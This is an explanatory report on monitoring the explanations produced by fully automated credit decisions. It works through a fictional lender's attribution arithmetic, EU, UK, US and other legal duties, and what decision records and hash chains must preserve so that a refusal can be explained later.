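# Monitoring the explanations of automated decisions that no person reviews

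## What is left to oversee when no one reads the explanations?

Banks, welfare offices, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions that their staff once made case by case, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, shortlist a candidate or remove a post. Many of these systems also produce an *explanation* for each case, a statement in numbers or words of why the system decided as it did. The explanation may go into a database or into a letter to the person concerned. Where a system handles thousands of cases a day, usually nobody at the organisation reads it. Overseeing such a system means finding out whether its decisions and explanations are sound without reviewing each case.

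A decision is *fully automated* if it takes effect without a person examining that case first. (Legal definitions differ. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, asks in its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) whether there was "meaningful human involvement".) Consider a fictional lender that receives 20,000 applications for small loans a day. A model (a program that a computer has fitted to past cases) answers each one using 200 inputs, such as income, time in the current job and missed payments. No employee looks at an application before the answer goes out. This arrangement is ordinary. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* gives the example of a website that returns an immediate yes or no to a loan application. If staff spent five minutes on each case, the lender would need about 208 people working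 eight-hour days and doing nothing else. If each explanation contains one number per input, the lender produces four million numbers a day.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the roles people can have in overseeing a system like this by cause and effect, while the usual terms, humans "in" or "on" the loop, blur them. A loan officer who must approve each answer is a gate, because no decision is issued without approval. If the officer does nothing, the applicant waits. An officer who watches a screen and can stop an answer before it takes effect is a switch, because the system runs by default. Any case this officer never opens goes through unexamined, and the applicant gets the machine's answer. Appeal provides less oversight than either, because a person gets involved only after the decision has taken effect, and only for applicants who object.

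The invented lender has no gate and no switch. It has only the arrangement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and review aggregate results. This scales well, but people discover harm to individuals late. Putting people back into the process helps less than it seems to. The same work warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. Reading the explanations doesn't reliably help either. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices were significantly less accurate when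 the machine's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

### How a program produces an explanation

Some models need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes, using three rules that anyone can follow. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in American courts that requires more than 130 factors. COMPAS is a *black box*, a model that outsiders cannot follow because it is secret, too complicated, or both. A second program has to produce an explanation of a black box afterwards. Rudin argues that no such explanation can match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. She advises using readable models wherever the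 stakes are high. That advice is worth considering for a lender with tidy, meaningful inputs, because she finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data. Lenders have still adopted black boxes, and the invented lender uses one.

The usual way to explain one is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. A reader can do the sums by hand if the lender's model shrinks to three inputs and a straight-line formula:

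score = 500 + 4 × (monthly income in hundreds of dollars) + 1 × (months in current job) − 20 × (missed payments in the past year)

The lender approves any applicant who scores 600 or more. Its average applicant earns $3,000 a month, has held the same job for 40 months, has missed one payment and scores 640. Ana earns $2,000 a month, started her job 10 months ago and has missed no payments. She scores 590, so the lender refuses her. Each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between Ana's value and the average applicant's.

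| Input | Weight | Ana | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (hundreds of dollars) | 4 | 20 | 30 | −40 |
| Months in current job | 1 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Missed payments | −20 | 0 | 1 | +20 |
| Total | | | | −50 |

The total, −50, is exactly the gap between Ana's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this rule for linear models with independent inputs as a special case of *SHAP*, a family of attribution methods that divide a prediction's distance from the average among the inputs. (The count has to start from the average score of 640. Their formula for the linear case prints the model's constant, here 500, as the starting point, and that adds up only if every input has an average of zero.)

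From these numbers the lender derives *reason codes*, the short standard phrases that it sends to a refused applicant. A program ranks the inputs that lowered the score, takes the largest few and looks up a phrase for each in a table. For Ana it finds "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and then "Length of employment", both of which appear on a sample refusal form in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008). Her clean payment record helped her, so the notice doesn't mention it. With 200 inputs, most go unmentioned. *Comment for 1002.9*, the commentary on refusal notices from the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

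That commentary also allows more than one starting point for the comparison. A lender may measure each factor from the average of all applicants, as above, or from the average of those who only just passed. Suppose the applicants who only just passed earn $2,200 on average, have been in their jobs for 36 months and have missed 1.1 payments, which gives a score of 602. Ana's income now contributes −8 and her time in the job −26, so the first reason on her notice changes from income to employment, although the model and the applicant are the same. Neither notice is false. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which derives refusal reasons in a similar way, acknowledges that the attribution rule does not determine which starting point to use. Someone at the lender has to choose one and be able to defend the choice.

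In a black box, the effect of one input can depend on another, so multiplying an input by a weight no longer gives its contribution. SHAP instead uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The program adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over all possible orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give an example using a variant that compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Whichever is added second is assigned the whole 4, so each averages 2. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, so a notice with room for two reasons lists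 delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The number of model runs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* sorts its inputs into six groups and needs 64 runs for each reference applicant, one for every combination of groups. Treating 200 inputs separately would take 2 to the power of 200 runs, a number with 61 digits. Programs used in practice therefore sample the combinations, assume that inputs are independent, or exploit the internal structure of a particular kind of model, so the lender often stores an estimate.

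### Fidelity and stability

*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation identifies what drove the model's output; some papers call it faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful even if the model's input was wrong. If a credit bureau reported Ana's income wrongly, "income insufficient" is a faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal, and a useful one, since it points her to the error. A correct total doesn't prove fidelity, because contributions of −10, −60 and +20 also add up to −50. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the total satisfies their three conditions, but their proof assumes a fixed convention for what the model receives when an input is absent, and conventions differ. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures of fidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which matters a good deal when a machine has to do the testing.

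*Stability* is how little explanations differ between similar cases, repeated runs or periods. It is much easier to measure than fidelity, because it requires only comparing explanations with one another, but it is a poor substitute. A second applicant, Ben, earns $3,500 a month, has been 10 months in his job and has missed five payments. He scores 550, with his income contributing +20, his time in the job −30 and his missed payments −80. If a programmer has swapped two labels in the lender's phrase table, so that the missed-payments column carries the phrase for income, Ben's notice will give insufficient income as the main reason, although his income raised his score. This false explanation is stable, because the lender will get the same notice if it runs the program again, if an almost identical applicant applies, or if Ben reapplies next month with the same record.

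A false reason can also be deliberate. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a creditor free to give unfaithful explanations could name a harmless reason when the real reason was a protected characteristic, such as race. Rudin describes the opposite error, in which an explanation suggests that a black box uses race when it does not. This can happen because age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a simple model that uses race could closely imitate a black box that doesn't. Instability is sometimes correct. If a lender refuses everyone with less than six months in a job, two otherwise similar applicants at five and seven months should receive quite different explanations.

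*Data drift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs that a deployed model receives. If the lender starts advertising to students and applicants' average income falls to $2,600, a program that still compares incomes with $3,000 will keep listing Ana's income first, although compared with current applicants her income contributes −24 and her time in the job still contributes −30. *Concept drift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer, as when a wave of layoffs means that long service no longer predicts repayment. Feature attributions alone cannot reveal concept drift, because the program computes them from the model, the application and the reference applicants, without using repayment data. The explanations can therefore stay the same while the decisions get worse.

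### Who uses an explanation that nobody reads

Few people outside engineering teams read explanations even before there were too many to read. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that the main users of explanations were engineers and data scientists, who mostly used them to check models before release. Some organisations had human experts review an explanation before any user saw it. The interviews are old and the sample was small, but they document a safeguard that the invented lender lacks. The lender's explanations still have four possible users, whose needs conflict.

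A monitoring program can check all four million numbers a day. It needs them in a fixed format, from the same method and the same reference applicants, because otherwise a change in the method looks like a change in the cases. One organisation in the interviews could already measure how far each input had drifted and wanted to know which of the drifting inputs affected the model's output, which attributions can show. The overall distribution of explanations can also change, which researchers call *explanation shift*. A program that has only the explanations cannot tell whether they are true, so it would pass Ben's notice.

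Engineers turn to explanations when something has gone wrong, and four reason codes are of little use to them. To reproduce a case, they need all 200 contributions, the inputs as the model received them and the exact version of the model. Auditors want the same material but have less reason to trust it. The financial firms that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had to put every deployed model through an internal audit, and saw explanations as a way to judge whether a model's reasoning was sound. To use them this way, an auditor must be able to recompute an explanation independently and confirm that the applicant was sent the reason the program produced.

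Only the applicant reads the explanation, and she sees only her own and has no access to the model. She needs a few true reasons that are specific enough to act on. Grouped inputs make this difficult. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* notes that a bad result for "revolving credit" does not by itself distinguish heavy use of a credit limit from a large balance or a low limit. Applicants do catch some errors. Ben, told that his above-average income is insufficient, may well wonder how that could be. But an applicant with a low income who was rejected because of missed payments would believe the same false reason, so complaints will undercount this kind of error.

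The lender therefore has to oversee the decisions, the explanations, and the system that produces the explanations, which consists of the attribution program, the reference applicants, the grouping of inputs and the table of phrases. Each can fail while the others appear to work. A model that rejects people who would have repaid may still have faithful explanations for every refusal. A sampling error can reverse the order of two nearly equal reasons on one notice without affecting the next thousand. The swapped labels do not change any decisions, so the lender's default rate and accuracy figures stay the same, and the lender sends out false reasons every day until someone checks the table.

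## What does the law require when no person reviewed the decision?

If Ana lived in the European Union, the invented lender could refuse her without an employee opening her application, but only on certain legal grounds. If she then asked, the lender would have to get a person to review her case and give her an explanation that matches what the model did. Both duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, adds duties on how the whole system is designed and run, most of which do not yet bind lenders.

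### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although its wording suggests a right that somebody has to claim. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody complains.

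The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. After the decision, an organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same safeguards.

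The GDPR gives a refused online loan application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers, so the lender needs one of the exceptions. Consent is a weak choice because an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing has not agreed freely. For the contract exception, the lender must show that automation is necessary, and its best argument is that it would otherwise need about 208 full-time reviewers. A regulator could answer that this only shows that people cost more than software, and the text of Article 22 doesn't settle whether that is enough to make automation necessary.

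SCHUFA also settled who counts as the decision-maker. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the agency. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to erase some entries as incorrect. The agency told her the score and broadly described its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the agency would have decided nothing and the bank generally didn't know how the score was calculated.

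A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every decision based on the score. The ruling doesn't specify how often the employee must depart from the score for the decision to count as human. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, though its 2025 report disclaims any legal interpretation.

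### What counts as an adequate explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator had turned a customer down because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing.

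The explanation she received contradicted the decision, and no safeguard inside the company had caught this. The Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what the company should give her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also included a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the other information.

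Instead of adopting that list, the CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone does not meet that standard, nor does a detailed account of every step. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. (The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used", but it is not binding.) The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be clear enough.

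This is easy to do for Ana, who missed the threshold of 600 by 10 points. She would have passed with $250 more in monthly income or ten more months in her job. Unlike her reason codes, these figures don't depend on which applicants the lender compares her with. This advantage is smaller in a model with 200 interacting inputs, because many combinations of changes would reverse a refusal and the lender has to choose which to mention.

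The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement, although the court does not use that term, and they matter most for explanations that nobody reads. Ben's notice gives his income as the reason for refusal because a programmer swapped two labels, so it fails the test even though the model correctly applied its own rules when it refused him. The judgment helps applicants less in finding such errors. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for the customer to check it against the real decision. The CJEU did not give her the means to test the model herself, but it answered that she can check the accuracy of her own data through her general right of access, and that the company must explain any difference between its real profile of her and the result it reported.

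Trade secrets can limit what an applicant sees, but a company can no longer cite them to refuse access outright. A company that wants to protect a formula, or data about other people, must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much to pass on. The ruling also bars an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A lender must therefore have the full technical explanation ready for the regulator or court to inspect, even if the applicant receives only a short one.

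### The AI Act: mostly duties about the system

The AI Act divides its duties between a *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no change to either definition. The invented lender built its model and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

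| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | The system, though logs may cover single cases |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output | The system |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override outputs and stop it | The system, with powers over single outputs |
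| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The system |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor operation, keep logs for at least six months, inform affected people | Both |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | The system |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to an affected person who asks | Single decisions |

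Only Article 86 directly covers explaining one decision to one person, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. The GDPR covers fully automated refusals, so Article 86 will matter more to applicants refused by an employee who used a model. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list what each entry must contain for a credit model. A lender could plausibly meet this requirement with logs that don't contain enough for an engineer to reconstruct Ana's refusal.

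The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date of 2 August. The high-risk rules in Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

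Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But a claim by Ana under Article 86 would probably still fail before December 2027, because the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a credit model as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. For Article 72, the Omnibus asks the European Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

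The European Parliament and Council also confirmed that the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This may matter more to the lender than the new dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender has no such deadline. If it launches its model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it could stay outside these rules for years. However, lenders regularly refit their models to newer data. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a refit with the same inputs and structure counts as a significant design change, so it is unclear how many credit models the Act will cover in its first years.

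None of this delays the GDPR or changes its Article 22, because the Omnibus amends only the AI Act and the regulations on civil aviation and machinery. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the Omnibus as one part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another part is a proposal to reword Article 22 so that a lender could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would settle the argument about the 208 reviewers in the lender's favour. The proposal has its own legislative procedure, and the current wording applies until Parliament and the Council adopt it.

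### Does oversight need a person for each decision?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Lawyers can read this in two ways. On the first reading, a lender may automate every decision as long as competent people supervise the system and can step in later. On the second, people are not overseeing the system if its decisions take effect before anyone has seen them.

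The text of the Act supports the first reading well. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Such a sliding scale would make little sense if a person had to approve every output. Article 14 also contains one rule about individual cases. At least two people must generally verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a street, separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have written the same rule for loans if they had wanted a person to review each one. The GDPR also expressly allows some decisions with no person involved, and the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact.

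The argument for the second reading starts with Article 14, under which overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret outputs, and disregard or override them. Nobody can override a refusal they have never seen. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers the time before an output takes effect critical, because a person can still prevent the harm. It also adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the overseer needs a means to intervene, enough information, real authority, and intentions that fit the role. The lender has no overseer at that stage to whom these conditions could apply.

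The same EDPS report nevertheless contains some of the best evidence against making a person approve each case. It quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer follows its rules correctly, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. It also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Requiring approval from people like these would delay Ana's answer without making it fairer. The finding is equally strong evidence against relying on later intervention, since the employee who reconsiders her case works for the same lender.

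On individual cases, the wording favours the first reading, because Article 14 does not require a person to review each loan decision. That doesn't make an appeals desk enough. Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, and Article 26 requires a deployer to assign that oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. An employee who waits for complaints sees only the cases of applicants who suspected an error. Under the first reading, the lender needs staff who watch how the system behaves, can open any case and can switch the system off. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the duty doesn't apply to anyone yet.

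Regulators have begun to describe the evidence such oversight would produce. The EDPS has published a checklist for EU institutions which, as DLA Piper reports, covers training, escalation procedures, decision logs, analysis of failures and the power to suspend a system. The EDPS also suggests measuring oversight, such as by how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. DLA Piper warns that a near-zero override rate is ambiguous, since the system may be excellent or the reviewers may be deferring to it. A lender without reviewers has no override rate and can count only successful appeals.

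### Rules outside the EU

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which generally prohibited significant automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit them. The new articles have been in force since 5 February 2026. A lender no longer has to prove contractual necessity or obtain explicit consent, unless it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. It must still tell applicants about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The lender is exempt from these duties only if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The ICO consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the British rules, Ana would have much the same remedies after a refusal, but the lender would have more freedom to automate the decision.

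American credit law focuses instead on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The CFPB's commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so Ben's notice would be unlawful in the United States too. These duties cover every refused applicant, whether a person or a program made the decision, and she doesn't have to invoke a right of access. But Regulation B gives Ana no right to have a person reconsider her case.

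California's rules on automated decision technology come closer to the European model. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must give notice beforehand and explain the logic and the outcome on request. It must also let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Lending decisions count as significant, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers. That includes most of what a consumer gives a lender when applying for a loan, so the new rights may do little for borrowers.

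Australia's duty starts on 10 December 2026 and is the lightest of these. An organisation's privacy policy will have to state what kinds of personal information its computer programs use for decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of these decisions the programs make or substantially support. Ana could learn from the policy that the lender automates loan decisions, but not why it refused her.

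### One refusal, and what the lender must produce

Suppose Ana lives in Vienna and received the lender's refusal this morning. The GDPR required the lender to tell her, when it collected her data, that a machine would decide and roughly how. It had to give her the same information about any data it obtained from a credit bureau. The lender must be able to show the notice as it read on the day of collection and name the Article 22 exception it relied on.

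Ana first asks for a person to review the decision. She attaches payslips showing that she earns $2,400 a month, not the $2,000 that the credit bureau reported. An employee who only reads the old score back to her hasn't usefully intervened. European data protection authorities expect someone with the competence and authority to change the outcome, according to DLA Piper. With the corrected income Ana scores 606, so the employee should approve the loan or have a reason for refusing that the lender could defend. The law doesn't guarantee her the loan, but it does mean that the employee needs to see the figures the model received and where they came from, and that the lender should record what she submitted and what the employee decided.

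Ana also asks for her data and an explanation, and the lender normally has one month to answer. She should receive a copy of the inputs, which would show her the wrong income if she had not already guessed it. The explanation has to reflect the model used to refuse her. If the lender has since replaced that model, running her application through the new one would explain the new model's result rather than her refusal. The lender therefore has to know which version and threshold it used, and what reasons it sent.

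If she complains to the regulator, more of the burden falls on the lender, because the GDPR makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complied. Relying on the GDPR's preamble, the CJEU found that the safeguards around automated decisions include sound statistical methods, correction of inaccurate data and measures against discriminatory effects. The lender can't demonstrate any of these from one applicant's file. It would need error rates, tests across groups of applicants and evidence that its explanations generally match its model.

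Deciding how long to keep these records is difficult. The GDPR forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. American lenders must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. Disputes can outlast both minimums. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the court ruled in December 2023. Dun & Bradstreet's customer won her case in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to get her explanation in February 2025.

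## What must be recorded so that a decision can be explained later?

Suppose Ana waits two years before she complains. By then the lender has refitted its model several times and changed the group it compares applicants with, and the credit bureau has corrected her income. What the lender can tell her depends on what it saved on the day it refused her. A *decision record* is everything it stored about that decision so that somebody can reconstruct and explain it later.

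*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) bases the contents of a record on four things a later reader may want to do: explain the decision, see how far it reaches, derive it again and challenge it. These uses lead to ten questions. Some are obvious to any engineer, such as what material the decision rested on and which rule applied. Others, such as what the decision does not establish and where the person can object, are easy to forget because the software runs without answers to them. Here is a full record of Ana's refusal by the three-input model.

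| Field | Entry for Ana | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 8,412 of 5 October 2026 | Is a record missing from the sequence? |
| Time | Received 09:14:02, decided 09:14:03, notice sent 09:15:10 | Which versions and rules were in force? |
| Inputs as supplied | Income $2,000 a month (credit bureau); 10 months in job (application form); no missed payments (credit bureau) | Where did each figure come from? |
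| Inputs as the model received them | 20; 10; 0 | What did the model actually work with? |
| Preprocessing version | 14 | How did the supplied figures become model inputs? |
| Model version | 3.2 | Which formula produced the score? |
| Score | 590 | What did the model conclude? |
| Threshold and rule | 600; lending policy 7, "refuse below threshold" | Why did that score lead to a refusal? |
| Outcome | Refused by program; no person examined the case | What was the decision, and who or what made it? |
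| Explainer version | 5, exact formula for linear models | Which method produced the contributions? |
| Reference data | Set 9: averages 30, 40 and 1; average score 640 | With whom did the program compare her? |
| Random seed | None, because the method does not sample | Could a second run give other numbers? |
| Contributions | −40; −30; +20 | How far did each input move the score? |
| Phrase table version | 7 | How did the numbers become words? |
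| Explanation sent | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested"; "Length of employment"; copy of the notice | What did the lender tell her? |
| Legal basis | Contract exception; privacy notice 6 | Why could a machine decide alone? |
| Limits | This application only; depends on the bureau's figures; not a finding that she would default | What may others infer from the refusal? |
| Route of challenge | Review desk, with address | Where can she object? |
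| Hash of record 8,411 | A code of 64 characters | Has anyone changed the earlier records? |

The lender stores Ana's figures twice, before and after a preprocessing program cleans and converts them for the model. If she had left the box for time in her job blank and the program had filled in the average of 40 months, she would have scored 620 and got the loan. A record of only her form would show an empty box, and nobody could calculate the score of 620 from that.

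Several rows are only version numbers, which are useless unless the lender also keeps the files they refer to. It must keep the old model able to run, along with the software it relied on. In the real system, which has 200 inputs, the rows for inputs and contributions become lists of 200 entries, and the rest of the record stays about the same length. If Ana later sends in payslips, the lender should add a new entry that refers to this one and leave the original unchanged.

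### Storing the explanation or computing it again

The lender could drop the contributions and the notice from the record and run the explanation program again whenever somebody asks. The trouble is that the program may no longer be working with the same things. Suppose the average income of applicants has fallen to $2,600 and the lender has refitted the model to newer data, which gives this formula:

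score = 520 + 3 × (monthly income in hundreds of dollars) + 1.5 × (months in current job) − 30 × (missed payments in the past year)

The original average applicant still scores 640, and Ana still fails. The explanation of her result now depends on which parts of the old system the lender has kept.

| What the program uses | Ana's score | Income | Time in job | Missed payments | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
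| Everything as it was on the day | 590 | −40 | −30 | +20 | Income |
| Old model, current reference applicants | 590 | −24 | −30 | +20 | Length of employment |
| Refitted model, old reference applicants | 595 | −30 | −45 | +30 | Length of employment |
| Refitted model, current reference applicants | 595 | −18 | −45 | +30 | Length of employment |
| Old model and reference applicants, corrected income | 606 | −24 | −30 | +20 | None, because she passes |

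Only the top row matches the notice Ana received. With current reference applicants, the program compares her with people who had not yet applied when the lender refused her. With the refitted model, it explains a decision the lender never made. With the corrected income, the result is an approval, so the program has no refusal to explain. An employee who saw only that result might tell Ana that the lender's system shows no problem with her application.

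If an explainer samples, its explanations can also differ between runs, because each run draws different combinations of inputs. The *random seed* is the number that starts the sequence of draws. With the same seed, data and software, the program should draw the same combinations again, so two nearly equal reasons will not switch order between the notice and the replay.

A stored explanation, by contrast, shows what the lender told the applicant but not whether it was true. Someone reading only Ben's notice could not tell that the labels were swapped. They could detect the error only by comparing the notice with the +20 that income contributed to his score. The lender therefore needs to keep both the explanation it sent and enough material to derive it again.

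Under a related rule, which Brandes takes as a model, American courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. The rule does not bind private lenders, but the same concern applies to them, because someone who writes a reason after a complaint already knows what objections it must answer.

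### What full records cost

Storing these records costs little. At eight bytes a number, 200 inputs and 200 contributions take 3.2 kilobytes, so a fair allowance for a compact record is 5 kilobytes. At 20,000 decisions a day, that comes to 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. If the lender prefers readable text, with a name and a source beside every input, a more realistic allowance is 20 kilobytes a record, or 400 megabytes a day and 146 gigabytes a year. A year of records in either format would fit on a single ordinary disk. For comparison, one day's file from September 2023 in the European Commission's public database of moderation decisions by online platforms holds 3,119,735 entries in 3.14 gigabytes, about one kilobyte each.

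Computing the contributions can cost more, depending on the model. Suppose the lender sorts its inputs into six groups, which requires 64 model runs per reference applicant, and uses 100 reference applicants. That makes 6,400 runs per decision and 128 million a day. At 10 microseconds a run, one processor finishes in 21 minutes. At a millisecond a run, it needs about 36 hours, so the lender must use two processors. If the lender instead treats all 200 inputs separately and samples 2,000 combinations of them for each reference applicant, it needs 4 billion runs a day. That takes one processor 11 hours at the faster speed and keeps 46 processors busy around the clock at the slower one. These speeds are assumptions, and a method that exploits the structure of the model may need far fewer runs. The lender has to compute contributions for every refusal anyway, because the notice depends on them,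 so saving them adds almost nothing to the cost.

Developers nevertheless seem to save explanations rarely. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All the projects showed some concern for matters such as privacy, fairness or explanation, but the researchers found that current practice left explanation figures such as SHAP values out of the logs. Shared code is a poor guide to what a regulated bank does in production, but the finding suggests that a lender will have to ask for these records specifically.

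### Showing that nobody has rewritten a record

The lender writes its own records and has an interest in what they contain. Brandes describes a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

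A *hash chain* would expose that. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. If the method is sound, nobody can in practice make another file that matches an existing file's code. The lender builds the chain as follows.

1. The program writes the first record of the day and calculates its hash.
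2. It copies that hash into the next record before calculating the next hash, so the new code depends on both records.
3. It repeats this for all 20,000 decisions, and the final hash depends on every record of the day.
4. At midnight the lender sends the final hash to an outside party, such as its auditor or a timestamping service, which notes when it arrived.
5. A checker can later recalculate every hash from the stored records and compare the last one with the code that the outside party holds.

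A toy version makes the effect easy to follow. Let each record consist of a score alone, and let its hash be the remainder after dividing (31 × previous hash + score) by 997. An applicant with 640, then Ana with 590 and Ben with 550, give the hashes 640, 490 and 785. The lender lodges 785. If an employee later raises Ana's score to 610, her hash becomes 510 and Ben's becomes 408. The employee can recalculate the whole chain in moments, but the auditor still has 785 on file. (In the toy, changing Ben's score to 927 would bring back 785. Real hash functions are designed to make such a repair impractical to find.)

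The outside party matters more than the chain, because without it the lender could rewrite every record and hash, and the new chain would look valid. Even with it, the lender can alter the day's records until the hash is lodged at midnight, so an organisation concerned about this should lodge a hash every hour.

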